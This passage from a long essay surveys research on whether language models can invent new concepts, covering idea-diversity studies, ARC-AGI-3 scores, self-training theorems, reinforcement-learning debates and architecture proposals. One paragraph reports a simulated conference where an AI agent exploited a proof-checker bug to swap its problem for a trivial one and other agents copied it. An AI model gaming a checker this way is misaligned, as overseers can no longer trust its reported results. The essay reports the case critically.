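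The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues had told the models that they were skilled at "synthesizing ideas", which might have encouraged them to combine papers. With a more neutral prompt, the number of ideas about disconnected work fell from 5,807 to 5,247 for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 6,094 to 6,368 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Still, both prompts invited the models to connect papers, because they provided a few and asked for an idea based on them.

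*The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) is further evidence that narrowness is not fixed. It describes models whose knowledge of a topic the researchers had deliberately restricted. These models' proposals regularly scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those of ordinary models, and pairing the models with a strong "mentor" model made their proposals about as feasible as ordinary ones.

It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. Bao and colleagues found more variety among reasoning models, but when Chen and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, the share of its ideas about disconnected work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. The two findings are compatible because hypotheses can differ in content while all having the form "connect A with B". Bao and colleagues also compared different models, while Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in one model.

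None of the four main studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Bao and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and o3. Tang and Yang tested four fairly small open models and GPT-5.4. Only GPT-5.4's ideas equaled human papers on the citation measure, but they were also the most similar to one another. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer models will automatically do better. Its agents averaged about 18% of the human level at proposing ideas that matched human researchers' ideas, and neither newer nor more capable models were consistently better at it. However, matching other people's ideas is a strange test of originality, and Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas, had the lowest quality ratings.

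More fundamentally, none of these measures would identify a new primitive. An embedding gives any text a numerical position, even a proposal that introduces a concept as important as the gene. The seven types of contribution put a new conceptual distinction in the same category as a routine proof, and the list of 273 atoms is fixed, so it can't register a new one. Most human papers don't introduce important new concepts either, so a model could match the human results exactly without ever changing a frame. The studies are better evidence about how widely models search when asked for ideas, and they suggest that the models tested search more narrowly than scientists do, at least by default.

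### A game without instructions

In the idea studies, people told the models what kind of answer they wanted. But the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of general intelligence, gives no instructions for the simple video games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

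Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers use only concepts they expect everyone to have, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

They also require the games to differ from one another, and they test this by compression. If two games each need a solution program of 100 lines, but a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both, the games are probably too similar.

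The score depends on how few actions a player needs. According to *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, an agent gets full credit for a level if it uses as many actions as first-time human players. It gets less credit for using more actions, up to 115% for using fewer, and none if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. The time an agent spends reasoning between moves doesn't affect its score.

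People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That test used the foundation's standard harness, software that passes information between the game and the model and is the same for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text and images available to a model as it works.

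The right score to compare with 0.50% is 62.7%, an enormous improvement in six months. Astra's two scores came from the same model, so better weights can't explain the difference between them. Many of its losses on the standard harness may therefore have come from losing track of what it had seen or worked out, not from an inability to infer the rules. If so, the result supports Cao and Yang's emphasis on memory, but it also suggests that developers can supply much of what is missing by adding software around an existing model.

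Practice could also explain some of the improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can train a model on millions of generated tasks that resemble a benchmark, and its authors believe that this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier versions. When they tested Gemini 3 on one of them, its reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. A model that had practised on thousands of generated games might recognise a kind of rule that a human player has to work out. Astra's scores alone don't show how much it had practised in this way.

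### Inferring rules and changing frames

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to fit into step 1 of the argument than a theorem or a coding problem. People designed the games, but they didn't tell the player which concepts matter in each game or what counts as success. To win, an agent has to infer both from what it observes.

It could do this by searching through descriptions it already knows how to write. In a hypothetical game, touching a yellow bar rotates a shape, and the player wins when the shape matches another one in the corner. A model can express that rule in English or Python before seeing the game. If it starts with 1,000 possible rules and each action eliminates half of the remaining rules, about ten actions are enough to find the right one. Testing the rules one at a time could take hundreds. Scoring agents by how few actions they take therefore rewards good search, and an agent could do very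 well without forming a concept that was new to it.

A search budget also helps with this version of the expressibility objection. Suppose an agent in the imaginary game forms the concept "rotator" on level 2, and the concept lets it finish level 5 in 20 actions instead of 200. For that agent, "rotator" works as a new primitive, even though anyone could define it in terms of touching and turning. Researchers could test this by deleting the concept from the agent's notes before level 5 and counting how many more actions the agent needs. They would also have to prevent the agent from working out the concept again from the rest of its notes.

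Even a positive result on ARC-AGI-3 would show frame change only on a small scale. The designers chose games that people can understand with concepts they already have, usually within minutes, so no player has to invent anything as unfamiliar as negative numbers once were. Their rule against similar games also limits how much a concept from one game can help in another, which makes the benchmark a poor test of reuse across domains.

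The games test the revision of standards even less. The designer fixes a hidden winning condition, and a player who misunderstands it fails. An agent may change its *belief* about the goal many times during a game without ever having to decide whether the goal is a good one. When mathematicians accepted −2, they had to decide what a number should be, with no hidden winning condition to discover.

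## Whether better search within a frame can lead to changing it

Step 3 of the argument is that better search within a frame does not by itself produce new primitives and standards. Tests of today's models cannot establish this, because next year's models may succeed where today's failed. Establishing it requires an argument that covers every system of a certain kind.

### A limit on learning from one's own output

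*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) proves a theorem about systems that learn from their own successes, as AlphaProof does. In the loop it studies, a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the system stores the accepted candidates and retrains the model on this store.

The theorem concerns the model's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Let S₀ be the support at the start, S₁ the support after one round of retraining, and so on. The theorem assumes that retraining never enlarges the support, so that each set lies inside the one before it:

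Sₜ₊₁ ⊆ Sₜ for every t.

It follows that every valid result the system ever discovers was already in S₀. The proof is by induction. S₁ lies inside S₀. If Sₜ lies inside S₀, then so does Sₜ₊₁, because it lies inside Sₜ. An output with zero probability at the start therefore has zero probability in every later round, so the model never generates it and the verifier never sees it. (The store must also start out empty, or contain only outputs that the model could have generated.)

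A better verifier doesn't change this. Liu's *Model Collapse Despite Ground-Truth Verification* points out that Lean can certify every proof it receives but can't supply proofs that the model never wrote or that an earlier filter discarded.

The assumption about retraining is natural in the simplified model that Avestimehr and colleagues analyse. In that model, retraining multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends on the output's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

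### Every string has some probability

For language models, though, the theorem is almost uninformative. A language model calculates a token's probability by raising the number e to some power and dividing by a total, so the result is never exactly zero. Every text that fits within the model's maximum length therefore has a nonzero probability. *BOReFT* (2026), a paper on steering language models towards high-scoring outputs, notes that measuring coverage by support alone would be trivial for this reason. A model's initial support includes proofs that mathematicians haven't found yet, as well as every faulty version of them.

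Avestimehr and colleagues recognise this and say that what matters for such models is *effective* support, the outputs that a model can generate with non-negligible probability on the available computing budget. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and no computer will ever produce it by sampling. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 1 in 23,000, which is well within reach. (The real chances are better in both cases, because many different texts can express the same proof.)

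Effective support can grow, however, so the induction no longer works. If retraining raises the typical probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.99, a proof that was out of reach at the start comes within reach later. The theorem doesn't establish whether retraining will do this. *BOReFT* contains a related result for its own method. Even if a model reliably reproduces all its training examples, there is no guarantee of how many other good outputs it can reach. This doesn't prove that the model will fail to reach them.

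In the simplified model of Avestimehr and colleagues, retraining can widen or narrow effective support. If the scores favour outputs that resemble accepted ones, accepting a lemma makes an undiscovered proof that uses it more probable. If the scores favour only the accepted outputs themselves, the system can become locked into them. Suppose two results start out equally probable and the system finds one of them. If each round of retraining multiplies that result's probability relative to the other's by e^0.1, or about 1.1, the other result is about 22,000 times less probable after 100 rounds. Its probability shrinks so quickly that the system may never find it, even if the loop runs forever.

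Developers can prevent this by anchoring, which means pulling each new version of the model back towards a fixed starting distribution. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that an output's probability then always stays within some factor F of its starting value B:

B/F ≤ probability ≤ F × B

They emphasize the lower limit, which keeps any possibility from fading away. The upper limit is a drawback, because if F is 10, retraining can never raise the probability of a proof that starts at 10⁻⁴⁶ above 10⁻⁴⁵. Weaker anchoring allows a larger F but gives less protection against lock-in. So in this model, a strong guarantee against forgetting possibilities also prevents remote ones from becoming likely.

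They also estimate that if the system's chance of encountering the jth most frequent valid result is proportional to 1/jᵅ, with α greater than 1, then the work needed to find D different results grows as Dᵅ. With α = 2, finding ten times as many results takes a hundred times as much work. A useful primitive can reduce this work by making many rare results more probable at once, as the functions in DreamCoder's library did.

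Verification also becomes harder as new valid results become rarer. Suppose half of a model's outputs are invalid, and the verifier accepts every valid output but also 1 in 1,000 of the invalid ones. When 5% of outputs are new and valid, about 1% of the newly accepted results are wrong. When new and valid results fall to 1 in 10,000 outputs, about 83% of the newly accepted results are wrong. Lean's kernel largely avoids this problem for correctness. But a verifier that judges whether concepts are worthwhile is bound to make mistakes, so more of the concepts it accepted would be bad as good ones became rarer.

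### Information from outside

The loop described so far gets only the verifier's verdicts from the outside world. A model that can run experiments or use tools gets much more. For example, it has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of guessing a random 40-digit number, but it can copy the number almost without fail once an instrument's reading of it is in the model's context. Avestimehr and colleagues accept that human guidance, broader exploration and combining existing results can all expand what a system can reach.

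Worked examples are another source of information. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives conditions under which a model can tell from examples in its prompt which task it faces, even if the written instruction is garbled in a way its training didn't cover. "Support" in the title refers to instructions, not outputs. The evidence against the wrong tasks grows as the examples accumulate. But the mathematics describes a choice among tasks the model already represents, not the creation of a new one.

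Experiments have a similar limitation. A thermometer measures a quantity that somebody has already chosen. If its readings don't fit any existing theory, that can be a reason to look for a new concept, but the system still has to come up with the concept.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers try to bring difficult solutions within reach. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute about whether it succeeds. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

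pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better than the original models with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable at what they could already do but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

An invented example with ten problems shows how both can happen at once.

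| | Average success with 1 attempt | Average success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 5% chance on each problem | 5% | 99.4% |
| After training: 60% chance on eight problems, none on the other two | 48% | 80% |

This pattern is plausible, because reinforcement learning can only make a model repeat successes it has already had.

But pass@k can exaggerate what the original model can solve. In some competitions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing then has a 63% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts, without solving the problem. Requiring a proof that Lean can check would remove most of this doubt.

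It is also hard to draw a clear line between greater reliability and new ability. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right without any feedback. If it succeeds at each step 10% of the time, it completes the task once in ten billion attempts. If training raises that rate to 90%, it completes the task about 35% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now complete a task that was previously out of reach.

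*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum introduces problems in a helpful order, usually from easy to hard. If a model solves a hard problem once in ten million attempts, a batch of sixteen attempts will almost never contain a success, so training on that problem alone achieves almost nothing. If practice on easier problems that share a step with the hard one raises the success rate to one in a hundred, about 15% of batches will contain a success, and the model can start learning from the hard problem directly. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore apply to the training methods they examined, and a different choice of problems could lead to a different answer.

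The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because a finished system's success doesn't show how probable the same proof was before reinforcement learning. Settling the dispute wouldn't decide step 3 either. A model might solve more problems because it has learned to write useful definitions or because it has become better at standard tricks, and pass@k would be the same in both cases. Researchers could try to tell these apart by giving the original model the definitions that the trained model writes. If the original model then did nearly as well, the training would have contributed mainly those definitions.

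### Einstein's lift

Zahavy (2026), who worked on AlphaProof at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that some discoveries need a kind of reasoning that language models lack. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If copper conducts electricity and this wire is copper, then this wire conducts. Induction infers the rule from many examples of copper wires that conduct. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. If a thread that looks like plastic conducts electricity, perhaps it has a copper core.

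His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began working on it in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its only known failure was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall with the same acceleration, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

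Much of the later work was closer to search. By 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found the right way to measure the curvature of spacetime, but they rejected it because they wrongly thought it disagreed with Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that current systems could in principle find such a mistake by trying different subsets of assumptions.

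Zahavy thinks a language model could not have proposed the equivalence principle. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost none in Newton's theory, so it would have had no reason to rebuild it. He also argues that Einstein relied on imagining what the physicist in the lift would feel, and that a model trained on text has no access to those sensations. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that language models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. His claim is that they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

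Zahavy makes a good case that prediction error isn't enough. But by Zahavy's own account, Einstein had another sign that something was wrong with Newton's theory. In it, gravity acts at a distance, which didn't fit with the newer theories that explained electricity and magnetism by fields. Zahavy thinks an AI could plausibly find such a contradiction by searching the scientific literature. If its developers rewarded it for resolving contradictions, it would have a reason to look for a new theory of gravity even when the old one predicted nearly everything correctly.

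Einstein's route may also not be the only one. Physicists later derived his equations by treating gravity as a field in flat spacetime and requiring the field's own energy to also produce gravity. This shows that the equations can be reached without imagining what it feels like to be in a lift. But these physicists already knew the equations they were aiming for, so their derivation doesn't show that anyone would have found the theory that way in 1907.

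His claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is stronger than his evidence. He cites two studies from 2024 in which models struggled with basic arithmetic, but models have since solved far harder mathematical problems. As a remedy, he proposes simulated worlds in which a system can act, but he says these are designed for physics. For mathematics, he suggests exploring the "abstract landscape of formal systems" instead. A model with access to Lean can already do this by changing a definition and seeing which theorems still hold. His argument is therefore weakest in mathematics, where AI systems have been most successful.

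### Proofs that no fixed frame is enough

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, claims to have mathematical grounds for doubt. Spivack (2026), in *No Fixed Frame Is Enough*, presents three results.

1. *No system contains a complete model of itself.* This generalises an argument of Georg Cantor's. Suppose a system has a numbered list of rules, each of which answers 0 or 1 for every whole number. Now define a new rule whose answer for the number n is the opposite of what rule n gives for n. The new rule differs from rule 1 on the number 1, from rule 2 on the number 2, and so on, so it isn't anywhere on the list.
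2. *Some fixed laws have no final explanation.* Spivack describes a simple deterministic law that produces an endless series of phases. Each phase has an adequate explanation, which keeps what was right in the previous one but can't be reduced to it. No single explanation of the permitted kind covers all the phases.
3. *Compression can't judge a change of frame.* To measure how well a theory compresses observations, we first have to decide what to observe. Darwin's theory changed which features of fossils counted as important, and a measure that keeps the old list of features can't give credit for that.

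The third is more a philosophical argument than a theorem. Spivack concludes from all three that being fixed disqualifies a frame. He thinks making a trained model larger doesn't help, because its weights are fixed.

The second result is narrower than this conclusion. In the abstract of the underlying paper, Spivack says he doesn't claim every deterministic system behaves this way, so the theorem leaves open whether physics or mathematics does. His *Introductory Essay* also limits the result to a "relevant reducer class", a particular set of admissible explanations. Lean has checked the core results, but that check doesn't show whether Spivack's definition of an explanation matches what scientists mean by one.

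The second result also creates a difficulty for his conclusion about fixed weights. The theorem rules out a fixed explanation that covers everything, but the law that produces every phase in the series never changes. A language model with fixed weights that writes definitions to a file and rereads them later might be more like that law than like any one of the explanations.

Spivack admits that all three results would apply to people too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem reveals a human advantage. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has true statements it can't prove, and they claimed that people can see that such a statement is true. But we can know this only if we know that the system is consistent, and Spivack, following earlier critics, points out that people can't verify their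 own consistency any more than a formal system can. Since people do change their frames, a result that applies equally to people and machines can't show that machines are unable to.

Spivack also describes a mechanical way of leaving a frame, which Alan Turing studied in 1939. The method starts with a formal system S₀ and adds the statement that S₀ is consistent, which S₀ can't prove if it is consistent. It then does the same to the resulting system, S₁, and so on. Each step makes new statements provable, which adding an ordinary definition does not do. The steps require no insight, so a program could carry them out. But the added statements all follow the same pattern, so the method falls far short of inventing a concept like entropy.

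### Searching for concepts

The opposing view is that changing concepts is itself a kind of search. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might go from human-level ability to exceeding that of large organisations, sets out the theory behind this view. Its theoretical ideal is AIXI, an agent developed by co-author Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It initially treats environments with shorter programs as more probable, updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

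In simplified form, a program of n bits starts with a weight of 1/2ⁿ. Suppose an old theory takes 100 bits, and a theory with a new concept takes 110. The new theory starts out 1,024 times less probable. If it then predicts each observation with certainty, while the old theory gives each a probability of one half, the two are equally probable after ten observations. After twenty, the new theory is 1,024 times more probable.

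AIXI would now act on a theory with a new concept, having only searched a fixed set of programs. So step 3 fails for an agent with unlimited computing power, at least for primitives. This doesn't apply to standards of success, because AIXI has to learn what earns it a reward but never evaluates whether the reward is the right one.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate its probabilities exactly, and crude approximations need far too much computing. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. Practical systems therefore need built-in assumptions about where to look. Genewein and colleagues point out that these assumptions speed up search but can exclude solutions, and that if they exclude too much, more computing won't help. They expect continued progress to need qualitative innovations as well as more computing, so they oppose step 3 less than Cao and Yang's summary suggests.

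Genewein and colleagues include a version of step 3, the "abstraction barrier", among the possible obstacles to progress. This is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, that systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to go beyond them. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new primitives unless an experiencing agent connects its symbols to the physical world. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity.

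That seems right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have worked it out either. Physicists needed more than two centuries, new instruments and new mathematics. A fairer test would let a large population of AI systems run experiments and pass on what they learned to later systems. The report leaves open whether the barrier is real, and notes that large groups of systems might become extremely capable even if individual systems can't get past it.

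A more practical version of the opposing case involves search at two levels. The lower level searches for solutions using a given set of definitions, and the upper level searches for better definitions, which are judged by how much they help the lower level. DreamCoder finds these definitions by comparing finished programs, but a language model could learn to propose good ones if it were rewarded for their later usefulness.

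How much credit a model gets for writing a useful definition depends on where the training task ends. Suppose a definition raises the model's chance of solving each of the next twenty problems from 10% to 30%, which adds four solutions on average. If developers train the model on one problem at a time and discard the definition after each, it gets credit for only 0.2 extra solutions, which may not justify the effort of writing the definition. If a single training task includes all twenty problems, the model gets credit for all four. Training on long software projects may already have this effect, since a model can reuse a good function many times before a project ends.

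This seems to be the best reason to doubt step 3. The developers have changed the length of the task but not the training method or the type of model. If models trained this way began to write definitions that helped with problems outside their training, better search would have produced new primitives.

The search may take a lot of computation, though. Testing 1,000 candidate definitions, with 100 attempts at each of 100 problems, takes ten million attempts. A model that has learned which definitions usually help can skip most of these trials, but it will have learned this from familiar kinds of problem. In physics, the system would also have to wait for experiments, which Genewein and colleagues expect to slow down the discovery of concepts. Mathematics has no such delay, so it is a good place to test whether search at two levels works.

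The upper level needs its own standard for deciding which definitions help, and people would still have to set it. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested and eventually organised a boycott. The cheating agents literally changed the frame, since replacing the problem also replaced the test of success. Search can therefore lead to changes of standard, but this case gives no reason to expect the changes to be good.

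### Building a successor

Language models might also help people build a different kind of system that can change its frame, even if they never become such systems themselves. Genewein and colleagues list the possible failure of today's neural networks as one obstacle to further progress, but they say that even AI systems below human level could speed up research on alternatives.

The report distinguishes three ways AI can contribute to better AI. AI can write better code and design better systems or chips. It can produce things that save effort later, such as proofs, software tools and training data. Groups of AI agents can also divide up work and specialise, though the report says that today's groups often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. The things that save effort later include useful definitions, so a system that can't build on its own concepts might still leave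 some for its successor.

The report also compares the supply of AI researchers with the growing difficulty of research. According to an estimate it cites, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The report estimates that "effective compute", which combines cheaper hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little over a year. But those artificial researchers would have to be capable of doing the job, and they would still have to wait for the results of large experiments.

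Adding researchers also helps less if they all miss the same things. If each of 100 researchers has an independent 1% chance of thinking of a necessary idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the hundredth may add nothing. This is a realistic concern, because the AI research ideas that Tang and Yang collected were more alike than human papers in nearly every field. People can reduce the problem by using different models and choosing some of the directions themselves.

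METR's work at Anthropic provides some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but the speedup METR found was in well-defined tasks on models of the existing type. Finding a different type of system is harder because researchers would need to recognise it when they saw it. A new design that is better at inventing concepts might do worse on existing coding and mathematics benchmarks, and an automated research program that relied on those benchmarks would reject it. Researchers could avoid this by adding tests of whether a system's definitions help others solve new problems.

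## Proposals for a different kind of system

Step 4 of the argument is that open-ended intelligence needs a different kind of system. Developers who train a language model differently or give it a memory still have a language model. Strictly speaking, they change the architecture only if they replace the network itself. By this standard, several proposals that sound like alternatives to language models are additions to them.

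### Intelligence as reducing discrepancies

Cao and Yang base their proposals on a general schema in which thinking reduces the mismatch between a system's present state and a goal. It has four main parts:

- R is the system's representational state, which includes its concepts, memories, tools and hypotheses.
- G is the target. It can be a whole family of acceptable states, such as any coherent explanation of some data.
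- D measures the discrepancy between R and G.
- T is an operation that changes R, for example by drawing an analogy, combining two concepts or creating a new one.

The system tries to keep the sum of the discrepancies along its path as small as possible. At each step, it chooses the operation T with the lowest value of

D(T(R), G) + λ × Ω(T, R)

Here Ω is a penalty that expresses a general preference, such as a preference for simple changes, and λ is its weight.

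Suppose a system has only the natural numbers and must solve four equations. Let D be the number of equations it can't solve. Two of them, x + 5 = 3 and x + 7 = 1, have no solution in the natural numbers, so D is 2. Adding the negative numbers would reduce D to 0. If λ is 1, the penalty for adding them is 1.5 and there is no penalty for doing nothing, the system adds them, because 1.5 is less than 2. If only one equation were unsolvable, D would be 1 and the system would not add them.

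A system that looks only one step ahead can reject a concept that makes things worse before it makes them better, as Copernicus's model did. Suppose the old concepts leave the discrepancy at 5 for three steps, while a new one raises it to 7 and then lowers it to 2 and 1. The new concept has the smaller total discrepancy, 10 against 15, but the system will reject it because 7 is more than 5.

A more basic problem is that the schema may not exclude anything. Cao and Yang let both G and D change along the way, since a system may discover new questions and new standards. This lets us choose G and D to fit every possible system, even a program that prints random letters. At every step, we can choose G to be the program's current state, and let D be 0 for that state and 1 for any other. With Ω set to zero, the program reduces discrepancy perfectly.

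Cao and Yang call their equations "schematic rather than algorithmic" and use them mainly to compare existing theories. They show that Bayesian inference, minimum description length and a theory of analogy all fit the equations. This isn't evidence for the equations, because equations that could fit any theory would fit these three too.

The schema excludes something only if we restrict how G and D may change. If we fix both in advance, it can no longer describe a change of standards. We could instead allow only changes that pass some outside check, as the Red Queen machine does with its anchor, but then the check determines what is excluded, and the schema doesn't specify which check to use. Cao and Yang's practical proposals therefore have to be judged on their own merits.

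### Additions to a language model

Next-token training rewards new abstractions only indirectly, so Cao and Yang would also reward a system for changing its representation in a way that makes later problems easier. DreamCoder's rule for adding functions to its library does this on a small scale, but Cao and Yang report no experiment with a language model.

Rewarding improvement can favor systems that start with worse concepts. Suppose the reward is the number of steps a new concept saves. A system that starts with clumsy concepts and shortens its solutions from 100 steps to 60 earns 40. One that starts with good concepts and goes from 50 steps to 45 earns 5, although its solutions are shorter both before and after. A fair test would train one model with this reward and another with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, then compare their final results on new families of problems.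 If the two models defined and reused equally useful concepts, the special reward would be unnecessary.

Cao and Yang also propose different training data, because most text shows people using concepts that already exist. Each example would record what someone could express before a concept existed, what problem remained, what the new concept was, and which later problems it helped to solve. Software version histories already contain something similar, since they show programmers replacing repeated code with a shared function. Records from science are less complete. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that people seldom record neatly how ideas develop.

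Current models' training data also covers the famous concepts, so a model can complete a story about the invention of eigenvalues from memory. Developers could instead use artificial domains in which the useful concepts have no existing names, but they would have to show that the skill carries over to real domains.

Cao and Yang propose a lasting store to keep new primitives after the model's context ends. A primitive would stay in the store only if it shortened solutions, made new tasks feasible or caused worse results when removed. The system would eventually train the most successful ones into its weights. Voyager and DreamCoder already keep lasting libraries, but storage doesn't ensure reuse, since LEGO-Prover hardly ever reused the lemmas it stored.

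Deleting unused primitives conflicts with Cao and Yang's wish to keep apparently useless concepts until their value becomes clear. If a good concept has a 10% chance of proving useful in any given month, a system that deletes concepts after a year without use will lose 28% of such concepts in their first year. If the chance is 2%, it will lose 78%. A longer trial period saves more good concepts but also keeps more useless ones.

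When a proper test would take years, Cao and Yang suggest using a *surrogate verifier*, a quick estimate of how an idea will turn out. A model could learn to make such estimates from records of past drug trials or proofs. If there are no records, the system could look for general signs of promise, such as how much an idea shortens the description of the data, or how well it predicts observations the system hasn't used.

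Choosing the highest-scoring of many ideas magnifies any errors in these estimates. If half of the variation in scores reflects real differences and half is random error, an idea that scores 10 points above average will typically be only about 5 points better than average. Cao and Yang therefore want to correct the surrogate whenever real outcomes arrive. If the surrogate still predicted outcomes poorly after many corrections, that would be a reason to abandon it.

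Concepts need new tests when nobody can yet describe their benefits. Cao and Yang call creating these tests *self-extending evaluation*. Their examples include writing unit tests for new code, designing intermediate experiments for a hypothesis, and trying out a concept in many contexts. Coding agents and the Red Queen machine already do some of this. But Cao and Yang don't provide a procedure for deciding when the standard itself should change, and that decision is the hardest part of the verifier gap.

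Even if all five proposals worked, step 4 would be true only in a weak sense, because they leave the language model in place.

### Predicting the next primitive

Momennejad and Raileanu would change what a model predicts. Where a language model planning a route predicts the next word, their system would predict the next operation, such as "compare two distances", together with a way of combining it with earlier ones, such as repeating it. The penalty resembles the one for tokens:

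penalty = −log P(next primitive and combining operation | earlier steps, W)

W describes the world the system is working in. For example, an agent that moves from land to water could keep the plan "search, interact, verify" and replace the primitive for walking to a place with one for swimming there.

Training would also penalise the system for using a complicated one-off operation when a combination of existing primitives would do. Momennejad and Raileanu want the smallest set of primitives that covers the tasks, but the smallest set isn't always the most useful. The operation NAND ("not both") is enough to build "and", "or" and "not", but using only NAND, "or" takes three operations and "exclusive or" takes four. Similarly, a minimal set would leave out concepts that can be defined from others, such as eigenvalues. A measure that counts the length of the solutions as well as the size of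 the set would avoid this problem. It would also favour packaging useful combinations as new units, which Momennejad and Raileanu also propose.

Developers could fine-tune an existing language model for next-primitive prediction instead of starting with a new kind of network. This would still be a bigger change than adding a memory, because the model would no longer predict tokens.

Momennejad and Raileanu report no experiment with this kind of training. The closest evidence comes from Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, who looked for reusable operations inside existing language models. Momennejad is one of the researchers on both projects. The main experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4 and proceeded in four steps:

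1. They recorded Phi-4's internal activity while it solved problems such as finding a short round trip through several cities, and sorted the activity into 50 clusters.
2. They labelled the clusters by looking at the words Phi-4 was writing at the time. For example, one cluster was active when it chose the nearest unvisited city.
3. For a given cluster, they averaged the output of 35 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. This gave them a vector, or list of numbers.
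4. They added the vector to Phi-4's internal activity while it solved a problem, and checked whether the corresponding behaviour became more common.

The table shows some of the changes from the model's normal behaviour.

| Vector added | Share of nearest-city routes | Number of different routes | Words about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | +56.1% | +72.0% | +104.3% |
| Generate a route | +4.8% | +143.9% | +25.0% |
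| Compare and verify | +29.5% | +48.4% | +706.5% |

Each vector had the largest effect on the behaviour it was supposed to control, but it also changed the others. The numbers are larger than the typical effect, because each is the largest result from several layers and strengths.

Lippl and colleagues also tried adding two vectors, one for finding the end of a path and one for comparing rewards. With both added, Meta's Llama-3-8B did a task that required both skills almost as well as it did with worked examples. The method failed in some other models. Some vectors from competition mathematics also affected how Phi-4 planned routes, whereas Momennejad and Raileanu describe transfer in the opposite direction.

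These results support the idea that models contain reusable operations. But those operations formed in models trained to predict tokens, which is a reason to doubt that a new objective is necessary. Choosing the nearest city is also a textbook method, so the experiments show that a model can reuse a familiar operation, but not whether it can invent one.

Momennejad and Raileanu suggest five measures that could help to settle this:

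- *Primitive Reuse Index*: how often a primitive turns up in unrelated families of tasks.
- *Compositional Depth Generalization*: whether the system can solve tasks that need longer chains of primitives than it met in training.
- *Primitive Discovery Yield*: how much newly found primitives improve the system's results and reduce the experience it needs.
- *Open-ended Curriculum Robustness*: whether its combinations still work when the mix of tasks changes.
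- *Transfer-as-Recomposition*: whether the same stock of primitives is enough when the rules of the world change.

The proposal includes no exact formulas or measured values for its five measures. The reuse index would be easy to inflate, since a trivial primitive like "copy this number" would turn up almost everywhere. Discovery yield is more informative because it measures whether a new primitive helps. A direct test would train two copies of a network with the same amount of computing, one to predict tokens and one to predict primitives, and compare them on all five measures. If the token-predicting network did as well, next-primitive prediction would lose its main justification.

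### Open-endedness in the eyes of an observer

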